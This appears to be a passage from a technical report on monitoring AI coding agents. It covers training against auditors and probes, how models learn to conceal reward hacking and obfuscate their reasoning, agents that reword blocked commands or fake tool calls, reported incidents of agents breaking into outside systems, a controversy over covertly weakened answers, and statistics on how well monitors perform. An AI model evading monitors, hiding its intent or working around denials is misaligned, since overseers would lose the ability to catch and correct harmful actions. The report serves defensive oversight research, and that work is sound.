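In the cases so far, the agent changed for reasons unrelated to the auditor. A developer could also use the auditor's verdicts to train the agent, by subtracting points whenever the auditor flags an action.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries a task many times, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An attempt avoids the auditor's penalty if it is harmless or if the auditor misses the harm. Training can therefore teach the agent to conceal harm, even if the agent never intends to deceive anyone.

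Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give figures that show when this happens. (Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.) A small model, Qwen3-4B, earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests. It could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Suppose an honest attempt passes 35% of the time, a flag costs 3 points and the auditor is right 90% of the time. The expected rewards are:

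- honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.10 × 3 = 1.25
- cheating: 0.5 + 3 − 0.90 × 3 = 0.80

Honesty earns a higher expected reward than cheating when the auditor catches 90% of the cheating. The two are equal at a detection rate of 75%. If the model finds a style of cheating that the auditor catches only half the time, the expected reward for cheating rises to 2.00, which is more than honesty earns.

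A similar conflict arises when the monitor reads the agent's reasoning. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* divides the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning. If cheating raises the first part and mentioning it in the reasoning lowers the second, the agent gets the highest reward by cheating without mentioning it.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model doing agentic coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, while a language model monitored its chain of thought. Monitoring the reasoning caught far more cheating than monitoring the actions alone. They then trained the agent against the monitor, which, according to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, taught it to hide its intent. The developer is then worse off than without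 the monitor's penalty, because the agent can keep cheating while the reasoning that used to reveal it looks innocent.

### What later studies added

Wong and colleagues found that models also learn to evade auditors that see only the output. When they penalised cheating that a language-model judge detected, most training runs still ended in cheating, but the model had learned to make it look legitimate. Explanations after the code appeared in 29% of cheating attempts, up from 5% without the judge, and printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose, which should keep the explanations from influencing it, but it would still see the printed test cases because they are part of the code.

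Keeping a second judge out of training gave little protection. The accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, evidently because the judges shared weaknesses. So a developer can't train the agent against one language model and then rely on another to show whether the agent has improved.

When the penalty came from a probe, the model first exploited mistakes the probe was already making. Later, the model's activations shifted so that the probe gave cheating lower scores, even though the model received only an ordinary penalty and no direct information about the probe.

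A judge's accuracy before training didn't predict how reliable it would stay during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated judges that made random mistakes. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated judges did as well as or better than real judges that were at least as accurate, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to exploit. Among the real judges, the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training.

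The reasoning can become less informative without any penalty on it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, observed this in their experiments, and propose an extra reward to counter it:

log P(answer, given this attempt's reasoning) − log of the average P(answer, given the reasoning from each attempt at the same question)

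The reward is high when the model's written reasoning makes its answer more likely than the reasoning from other attempts does. A model that writes out a genuine solution and then gives a cheating answer gets a low reward, because the solution doesn't lead to that answer. In a mathematics task where any negative number counted as correct, adding this reward reduced cheating even though the model was also being trained against a monitor. The method rewards a close link between reasoning and answer, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will reveal what a monitor is looking for.

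Developers have also accidentally let a model's chain of thought (CoT) affect its reward. OpenAI investigated one such accident and concluded that it was unlikely to have had substantial effects. A reviewer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports several such accidents at Anthropic and warns that the effects could spread if a developer uses the affected models to start off the reasoning of later ones.

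### Whether to use the signal at all

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Because the assistant and observer share weights, training that rewards the assistant for clean reports might also make the observer more lenient, and the developer would see the same improvement in the reports either way.

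Withholding the signal from training also has a drawback. If an auditor keeps catching an agent trying to delete colleagues' branches, and the developer never trains on those cases, the agent will keep trying and some attempts will get through. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) is unsure whether training on signals from inside a model would be good overall, but argues that it could plausibly help safety a great deal and that failing to research it would be a clear mistake.

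*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) offers the best evidence for this side. The researchers trained models to lower a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty. The models soon evaded a frozen probe, lowering its score while still giving harmful answers. When the researchers instead updated the probe after every training step to follow the model's changing activations, honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss of general ability. New probes trained afterwards still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

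The trained models rarely refused harmful requests. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers were garbled. The probe score indicated what to avoid but not what a good answer looks like. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the method would still work under stronger training pressure.

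Wong and colleagues tried a milder use of an auditor's verdicts called screening, which drops flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. When the auditor was a probe, screening stopped the model's activations from shifting to evade it, though the model could still cheat in ways the probe had always missed. Screening brought no benefit when the auditor was a language-model judge. In a medical chat task, combining screening with a lower threshold and easier training problems cut sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward.

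A developer can therefore reasonably train against a detector, as long as a different check decides whether the agent is safe to use. That check should also be of a different kind, since Wong and colleagues' judges shared so many weaknesses. Having people judge a sample of real actions is the safest choice, because it doesn't depend on another model having different blind spots.

### Which data to keep apart

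| Data | Use it for | Keep it out of |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and reasons from the auditor in use | Blocking actions, alerting people, finding weak rules | The agent's rewards and training examples |
| The auditor's final test cases | Comparing versions of the auditor and the agent | All training, tuning and threshold setting |
| Stored harmless examples | Resetting thresholds after an update | Training the agent or the probe |
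| Labelled examples for a probe or observer | Refitting it | The final test |
| Reasoning from a model that trained against a monitor | Studying what went wrong | Training later agents |

The easiest mistake is probably to train a new agent on logs of the old one. In Claude Code, those logs include the auditor's denials and its reasons. Suppose the agent tries to delete remote branches, reads why the auditor blocked it, rewords the command and succeeds. If the developer selects training examples by whether the agent finished the task, this session qualifies, and the next agent learns how to get past the auditor even though the auditor's verdicts were never part of a reward. Before training, the developer should remove sessions in which the agent worked around a denial. Sessions in which it stopped to ask the user are safer to keep, provided the developer removes the auditor's reasons from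 them.

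## Inspecting and testing the overseer

The logs that a developer should keep out of an agent's training are also what customers, regulators and outside evaluators need to judge the oversight. One of them may be trying to work out, months later, why an auditor let an agent delete the wrong branches. If the log contains only the word "allowed", they cannot tell whether the policy was too loose, the auditor misread it, or a software fault cut the user's message from the input.

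### What belongs on the record

Six items would settle most such questions: the written policy, the exact input, the score with its threshold, the stated reason, the versions of the software and models, and what happened next. A separate auditor and a self-check leave different records of them:

| Item | Separate auditor | Self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The text in the auditor's prompt | The text of the question; any rules learned in training exist only in the weights |
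| Exact input | Whatever the developer sent, often a shortened transcript | The whole conversation, sometimes with hidden reasoning that a customer can't read |
| Score and threshold | Both, if the auditor gives a score | Both, if the agent gives a score |
| Stated reason | Usually a short text that goes back to the agent with a denial | Often one sentence or nothing |
| Version | The auditor's model, plus the harness | The agent's model, plus the harness |
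| What happened next | In the agent's log, which the developer has to link to the verdict | Later in the same conversation |

The full record lets an outsider rerun a separate auditor on the same input. In a self-check, the judge has the whole conversation, so there is no question of what the developer left out of a shortened transcript. In both designs, the record has to include the actions the judge allowed, because these include every action it should have blocked but didn't.

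Missing records can hide entire incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent's search, which missed some of the relevant files. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts requested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then ran a simple scan over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The company found no further cases as serious as the four.

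An agent may also tamper with the record of its actions. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigators reviewed roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and found that agents had successfully faked tool calls in at least 96. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical. At a minimum, the logs should be stored where the agent can't edit them.

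### Why a written reason is weak evidence

A stated reason can suggest what an auditor got wrong, but it doesn't prove how the auditor reached its verdict. Language models write reasons the same way they write everything else, one likely word after another. If the auditor gives its verdict first, the reason can't have produced it. If the reason comes first, it can influence the verdict, but so can anything else in the context that it doesn't mention, such as an agent's confident tone.

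Research on unfaithful reasoning has found such gaps in several forms. The reasoning of Khursheed and colleagues' models included arguments that the models' rules didn't apply, although the reward had changed their behaviour. Guo and colleagues' model gave wrong explanations for some of its refusals, and the reasoning of OpenAI's policy-reading models can include invented material.

Training rewarded the observer role for correct answers about the agent's behaviour, not for good explanations of its own verdicts. A self-check may therefore not explain its verdicts any better than a separate auditor, even though it can draw on the computation behind the agent's action.

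An assessor can test an auditor's stated reason by changing the facts it relies on. Suppose an auditor blocks the branch deletion, and its stated reason is that the user never mentioned the server. The assessor adds "on the server" to the user's message and runs the auditor 20 times with each version. If it blocks 19 of 20 runs with the original message and 2 of 20 with the new one, the missing words affected the verdict. If it still blocks 19, the stated reason was at best incomplete, perhaps because the auditor would block any irreversible deletion. The assessor should also change things the reason leaves out. If the verdict flips when the agent's reassuring update is removed, the update influenced the verdict even though the stated reason omitted it.

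Edits like these bring back the off-policy problem when the self-check shares the agent's context, because the model is then judging a history it didn't produce.

Assessors who use a model to read the logs can't rely on its written reports without checking them either. MINT Research reports that in the Hugging Face investigation, analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and sounded too confident. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

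### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

Tests with known answers are stronger evidence than an auditor's explanations. One such test compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of a real permission request, so approving it did no harm.

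Anthropic published the totals for people and for auto mode, and the number of commands that only one of them stopped. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. If the testers had acted as a second check behind auto mode and behaved the same way, they would have raised the total only to 89.6%. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only a little of the gap between testers and auto mode, because even fresh testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands.

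The study doesn't show that people are bad at reviewing agents in general. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its permission requests, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention. The testers may have been careless because they had no work of their own at stake, or unusually careful because they knew about the evaluation. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike deleting some old branches.

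Two missing numbers limit what an assessor can conclude from the 89%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study, and an auditor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's false positive rate comes from a separate test on ordinary tool calls. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different dangerous commands the testers saw. If they saw only 20, auto mode's score would depend on its verdicts on those 20, however many people took part.

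Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

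This evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The comparison also leaves out the sessions that the pipeline didn't flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm, and the pipeline flags all six. If it flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

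### The retest by Apollo Research

Developers can tune an auditor to the cases they already know, a different weakness of company testing that Apollo Research's two-week test addressed. Apollo drew its synthetic attacks from three datasets, covering broad failures, data leaks and threats to safety. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks with recommendations, but withheld another for the retest.

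The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all attacks, including both the held-out ones and those Anthropic had seen. For the held-out attacks alone, Anthropic reports only that about half of the old misses were caught and about 2% of the old catches were missed. If the miss rate for these attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 7.8%. That is close to the combined figure, so most of the improvement seems to extend to new attacks.

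Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't a miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points and they are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate isn't necessarily lower, since an openly malicious action in an ordinary session may be easier to spot than an honest misreading of "clean up". At launch, auto mode missed a larger share of real overstepping than of synthetic data leaks. The retest didn't include a new false positive rate, so it doesn't show whether the stronger classifier interrupts harmless work more often.

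Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, Claude was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs), which would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. These cases show that the classifier sometimes prevents serious damage, but readers can't calculate a miss rate from them because they include only actions that were blocked.

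### OpenAI's tests of Auto-review

Trębacz and colleagues tested how often Auto-review gets in the way on real internal traffic, and how often it stops harm mostly on synthetic cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| All actions, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% went ahead |
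| Synthetic cases of overeager agents | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections: hostile code, stolen secrets and uploads | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections of all kinds, including deletions and tampering with data | 90.2% denied |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test for monitors | At least one action denied in 96.1% |

Most of the actions never reached the reviewer, so the 99.93% measures how rarely users meet a denial rather than how accurate the reviewer is. The 90.3% is the most relevant figure for a developer worried about lost branches, because that test includes irreversible operations by agents that overstep, and about one in ten such cases got through.

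The two figures for prompt injection differ because the higher one leaves out some categories of attack. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but it means that some of the labels were doubtful, so the test can't give a precise miss rate. An assessor would want to read the missed deletions.

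The MonitoringBench score counts a session as caught if the reviewer would deny at least one action in it, even a harmless one. A reviewer that denied 1% of requests at random would score 39% on sessions of 50 requests (1 − 0.99^50). OpenAI's 96.1% is far above that, but the score would be easier to interpret if it counted only denials of the harmful step.

These figures don't weaken OpenAI's warning that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, because a test made up of suspicious requests can't measure how well the reviewer would do against a model whose requests all look innocent.

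### What outside evaluators can work out

Anthropic and OpenAI also monitor the agents that their own staff use. Much of this monitoring is offline, meaning that a separate model reads the transcripts after the agent has acted and people examine what it flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't judge how well this offline monitoring works from what the two companies publish. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

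Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A more useful figure would follow an attack through the whole process:

share of attacks caught = share of activity monitored × share of monitored attacks that reach a person × share of those that the person escalates

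Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity and the monitor flags 80% of the attacks in that activity. If later filters discard a quarter of the flagged attacks, 60% of the monitored attacks reach a person. If reviewers escalate 90% of those, the company catches 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.90, or 49%, of all attacks. Publishing only the 80% figure would be accurate but would greatly overstate how many attacks the company catches. GovAI asks companies to report each share in this formula, along with the delay between an attack and its detection. It also asks that synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, because the other numbers mean little if they don't.

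An evaluator who sees unpublished evidence can reach a different view from the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They read the internal version of the August 2026 report. The public version has an appendix on monitoring, with sections on its evaluation and limitations, but it omits some examples. Those examples made the monitoring look weaker to METR than the public evidence had suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because the safeguards had been shown to work.

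The terms of such a review affect how far readers can rely on it. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and their conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research rather than monitoring, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much of the conclusion depends on evidence they can't check.

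Evaluators can also attack a monitoring system directly. A METR staff member spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic in early 2026, and METR and Redwood Research each sent an employee to do the same at OpenAI later in the year. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Tests like these can reveal weaknesses that a company doesn't know about and so can't put in its report.

### The dispute over invisible safeguards

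Publishing how a safeguard works may help people evade it. This problem became public in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model's system card, a 319-page document on its safety, described a new restriction on requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. When Fable 5's safeguards detected such a request, they would make the model's answer less effective without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reprints the passage, which lists several possible methods, including changing the prompt and adding steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's activations). The safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity instead openly passed flagged requests to a weaker model.

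Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up competitors who were willing to break its terms of service, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reasons for keeping it secret. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. An attacker who gets a notice with every refusal can change one phrase at a time until the notice disappears, but without notices has to judge from each answer whether the model held something back.

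Critics objected mainly to the deception. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes their view that users expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a further worry that the restrictions and secrecy would hold back academic research.

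Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the release and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company also warned that, with this change, more harmless requests might be flagged while it refined the classifiers.

The critics had the stronger case, because an invisible change to an answer also prevents inspection. Someone who tested Fable 5 on AI research tasks could have measured a weakened model without knowing it. Users couldn't report false alarms they couldn't see, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the 0.03% figure. Secrecy is easier to defend when it covers only a threshold or the exact wording that triggers a check. Users also can't see the verdicts from Anthropic's background self-assessment, but the assessment doesn't change the answer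 they receive.

OpenAI has been more open with Auto-review, which is open source. Anyone, including an attacker, can study how it works, although the model behind it remains closed. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, but no published comparison shows whether keeping the code secret would have made that harder. A developer with good reason to hide a detail from the public can still show it to an evaluator in confidence.

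### A checklist for an assessor

1. Get the policy that was in force on the relevant date, with any rules the customer added and the versions of the agent, the judge and the harness.
2. Draw a random sample of verdicts, including approvals, and ask for the exact input behind each one. Rerun the judge on them and count how often the verdict changes.
3. Compare the number of logged actions with an independent count, such as the provider's usage records. Confirm that the agent can't edit the logs.
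4. Ask for the miss rate and the false positive rate at the threshold in use, and for the number of different cases behind each.
5. Find out who wrote the harmful test cases and whether the developer saw them before tuning the judge. Ask for results on held-out cases separately.
6. Test stated reasons by changing the facts they mention and some that they don't.
7. For a self-check, ask for results on actions that the agent itself produced.
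8. For offline monitoring, ask what share of activity it covers in each kind of deployment, what share of synthetic attacks reaches a person, what share of those the person escalates, and how long detection takes.
9. Follow a sample of denials to the end of the session, and look for agents that reworded a blocked action until it passed.
10. Ask whether any safeguard changes an answer without telling the user.
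11. Publish the terms of the assessment: what the developer showed you, whether it could veto or redact your findings, whether it did, and which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.

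## Combining a self-check with a separate auditor

A developer can use both a self-check and a separate auditor. A command that deletes the wrong branches then runs only if both the agent's own check and the auditor miss it. The second check takes computing time and raises false alarms of its own, so it is worth adding only if it catches enough of what the first one misses.

### The chance that both miss

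Suppose the harness blocks an action whenever either judge flags it. If the judges' miss rates are m₁ and m₂, both miss a harmful action with probability

m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where r is the correlation between their misses. The first part is the chance for two independent judges, and the second part adds the misses they share. If each judge misses 20% of harmful actions, the square root comes to 0.16:

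| r | Both miss | Extra catches from the second judge, per 100 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% | 0 |

Adding a second judge increases false alarms if either judge can block an action. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, one judge alone stops 100 of every 10,000. Two independent judges stop 199, and two whose false alarms have a correlation of 0.5 stop about 150. If the harness blocked only the actions that both judges flag, two independent judges would stop one harmless action in 10,000 but let through 36% of the harmful ones.

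A developer can also catch more harmful actions by lowering the threshold of a single judge, so a fair comparison between one judge and two holds the total number of false alarms fixed. If the auditor alone misses 12% of harmful actions when its threshold is low enough to stop 150 harmless ones, a second judge with r = 0.5 adds nothing.

A low r doesn't guarantee that a second judge will be useful either. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, auto mode missed 11% and the human testers missed 86%. With miss rates that far apart, r could not have exceeded 0.14, so the observed value of about 0.09 doesn't show that their misses were nearly independent. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed. The share of one judge's misses that the other catches, here 5.2%, is easier to interpret than r and measures the benefit a developer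 wants from adding a second judge.

### How often judges share errors

Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and an external classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two external classifiers. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They compared how the classifiers ranked attempted attacks, so the result doesn't give a value of r for the formula.

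Studies of judging panels do supply values, for other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

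With k = 9, the judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The people who labelled the items also disagreed on many of them, but Kohli attributes little of the shortfall to difficult items.

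Choosing an auditor from a different developer may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56 on average. Across all six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). The model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, where the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

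The lowest correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, 0.07, was between leading models and small open ones. The small models were wrong about 34% of the time. Treating these errors as misses, the formula gives roughly:

| Pair | Error rates | r | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 8% and 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% |
| One leading, one small open model | 8% and 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% |

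The much weaker model is the better partner by this measure. But it is wrong a third of the time, so it would also stop many harmless actions if it could block them. A stricter threshold would reduce its false alarms but increase its misses, which might remove the advantage. In a majority vote, the three leading models were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six leading and five small models.

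None of these studies measured r for a self-check and an auditor judging the same agent's commands. It might be low because the self-check can use the agent's activations, while a reasoning-blind auditor reads a different text. But the branch deletion suggests it might be high. When Anthropic's classifier missed harmful actions, it was mostly because it read too much permission into the user's words, and an agent that has just issued the deletion has probably read "clean up old branches" in the same way.

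A developer can measure how much the two judges' misses overlap by running both on harmful actions that the agent actually took and counting those that neither flagged. This requires a fair number of cases, because chance could easily hide the difference between independent and correlated misses in a small sample. With 52 cases and two judges that each miss 20%, about two joint misses would suggest independence and about six would suggest a correlation of 0.5.

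### What the pull requests can and cannot show

Software projects already pair AI authors with AI reviewers on a large scale. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 pull requests that one AI product had written and at least one AI product had reviewed. The same product reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 that had both kinds of review.

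Three of the four reviewers with enough data left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on pull requests from their own product than on other pull requests, although leniency toward their own product might be expected to result in fewer. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex, showed almost no difference. But a small number of pull requests with very many comments accounted for most of the gap, and the two groups of pull requests may have differed in size, programming language and project.

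The data can't show whether a different reviewer catches more bugs, because they count comments rather than bugs found. Two products may also run on the same model, and one product may use several. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say they can't assess shared failures because they know neither the models nor the true defects. They propose planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the author's model, a related model and an independent one. An agent's developer would learn far more from the same experiment with planted commands than from the current pull request data, although testing the self-check would also require cases that the agent produced itself.

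### Four layers for a coding agent

The order below puts the cheapest and most predictable checks first and gives each layer only the power that its evidence supports.

| Layer | Power | Added model calls | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and sandbox | Block, or require a person's approval | None | Negligible |
| Self-check | Make the agent reconsider, or raise an alarm | One short question per response | None in the background; one short answer if the harness waits |
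| Separate auditor | Block | One for each action that leaves the sandbox, two if a quick first stage flags it | One or two round trips |
| Human review | Approve or refuse what remains | None | However long the person takes |

Fixed permissions suit anything the developer can state exactly. A team can protect its important branches on the server, so that no command from the agent can delete them. It can also require approval for every command that starts with "git push", which includes the usual command for deleting a remote branch, though this also interrupts routine pushes. An instruction given in conversation is less reliable than a fixed rule. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that auto mode's classifier treats a user's "don't push" as a reason to block pushes, but it rereads the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation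 and drops that message.

The self-check comes next because it takes little enough compute to run on everything, including edits that never reach the auditor. The formula for joint misses doesn't apply to those edits because only the self-check reviews them, so it can be useful there even if it makes the same errors as the auditor. When it flags a command, the harness can ask the agent to reconsider before anything runs. A false alarm then adds a little extra generation but doesn't interrupt the user. If the agent still chooses to continue, the harness sends the command to the auditor, even if it would normally skip that review.

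The self-check should not be able to approve an action on the auditor's behalf, because it may be lenient towards the agent's own work. The harness also shouldn't pass the self-check's explanation to the auditor. That explanation is the agent's own account of its behaviour, which reasoning-blind auditors are meant not to see.

The separate auditor can block actions, and it should judge at least every action that can't be undone. The time it adds depends on how many actions the sandbox leaves for it to judge. Suppose 72 of every 1,000 actions reach the auditor, as in the Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, and its quick first stage sends 8.5% of them to a slower second stage, the rate for harmless actions in auto mode at launch. That makes about 78 calls. If each takes two seconds, an assumed figure, the auditor adds a little over two and a half minutes per 1,000 actions. A harness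 can avoid some calls by reusing verdicts. Claude Code does this for network connections, and keeps an approval for a given destination only until new content enters the conversation.

### When the auditor doesn't answer

If the auditor times out, an irreversible action should not run. Claude Code follows this rule and can show users a message that auto mode "could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". Letting the action through would leave more actions unchecked in long sessions, because a conversation can become too long for the auditor to read. It would also let an attacker bypass the auditor by making it fail. For the same reason, the self-check shouldn't approve actions in the auditor's place during an outage.

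If an action is blocked whenever the auditor fails to return a verdict, and 0.5% of calls fail this way, those failures alone interrupt more harmless work than the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic reported for auto mode. One retry would cut the 0.5% to 0.0025% if failures were independent. Anthropic says that Claude Code retries temporary failures of its requests up to ten times, with growing delays. But retries also tend to fail during an outage, so a team that can't wait needs a second auditor with its own tested threshold.

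When the auditor returns no verdict, the harness should also tell the agent so, because an agent that mistakes an outage for a denial may abandon a good plan. OpenAI reports timeouts to Codex separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. A sensible harness would keep the deletion paused, let the agent continue with work it can reverse, and queue the command for a person to review.

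Users most need a list of the actions the classifier blocked when a session runs unattended. Auto mode originally ended an unattended session after repeated denials, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude now keeps working without running the blocked action. The user may therefore return to find that Claude finished a report but didn't do a cleanup because it was blocked.

### What to leave for people

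People should decide the cases that the other layers can't settle: actions for which a rule requires approval, repeated denials, commands without a verdict, and changes to important shared systems. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Fewer requests should help people pay attention, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. For the branch deletion, showing the user the 14 branch names, who last changed each branch and the auditor's objection would be better than showing only the command.

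A later code review may not supply the missing human judgement. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. A team that relies on human review at that stage has to require it. By default, auto mode blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no person has approved, and a rule on the server can block such merges for every agent.

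### Three cases

For a small team that uses a hosted model and can't retrain it, the best choice is probably to use the sandbox, permission rules and separate auditor that come with its coding tool, without adding a self-check. Building more safety instructions around the model has had uneven results. Khan and colleagues tested such a system on six models, and it significantly reduced unsafe replies on the two weakest but not on the other four. An early version also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average response time from 4.8 to 6.1 seconds. One simple part of the system, marking text from outside sources as data rather than instructions, eliminated successful prompt injections on all six models. The team can copy that part with little effort, though each result came from a single run.

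The team should reverse this choice if its agent can't do anything irreversible, for example because it works on a disposable copy of the project with no network access. A self-check and a review of the finished work may then be enough. If a contract prevents the team from sending its code to a second company, the same model in a fresh context is the natural substitute for an outside auditor. The team should use a self-check alongside the auditor if it finds in its own logs that the self-check catches a good share of the problems the auditor misses.

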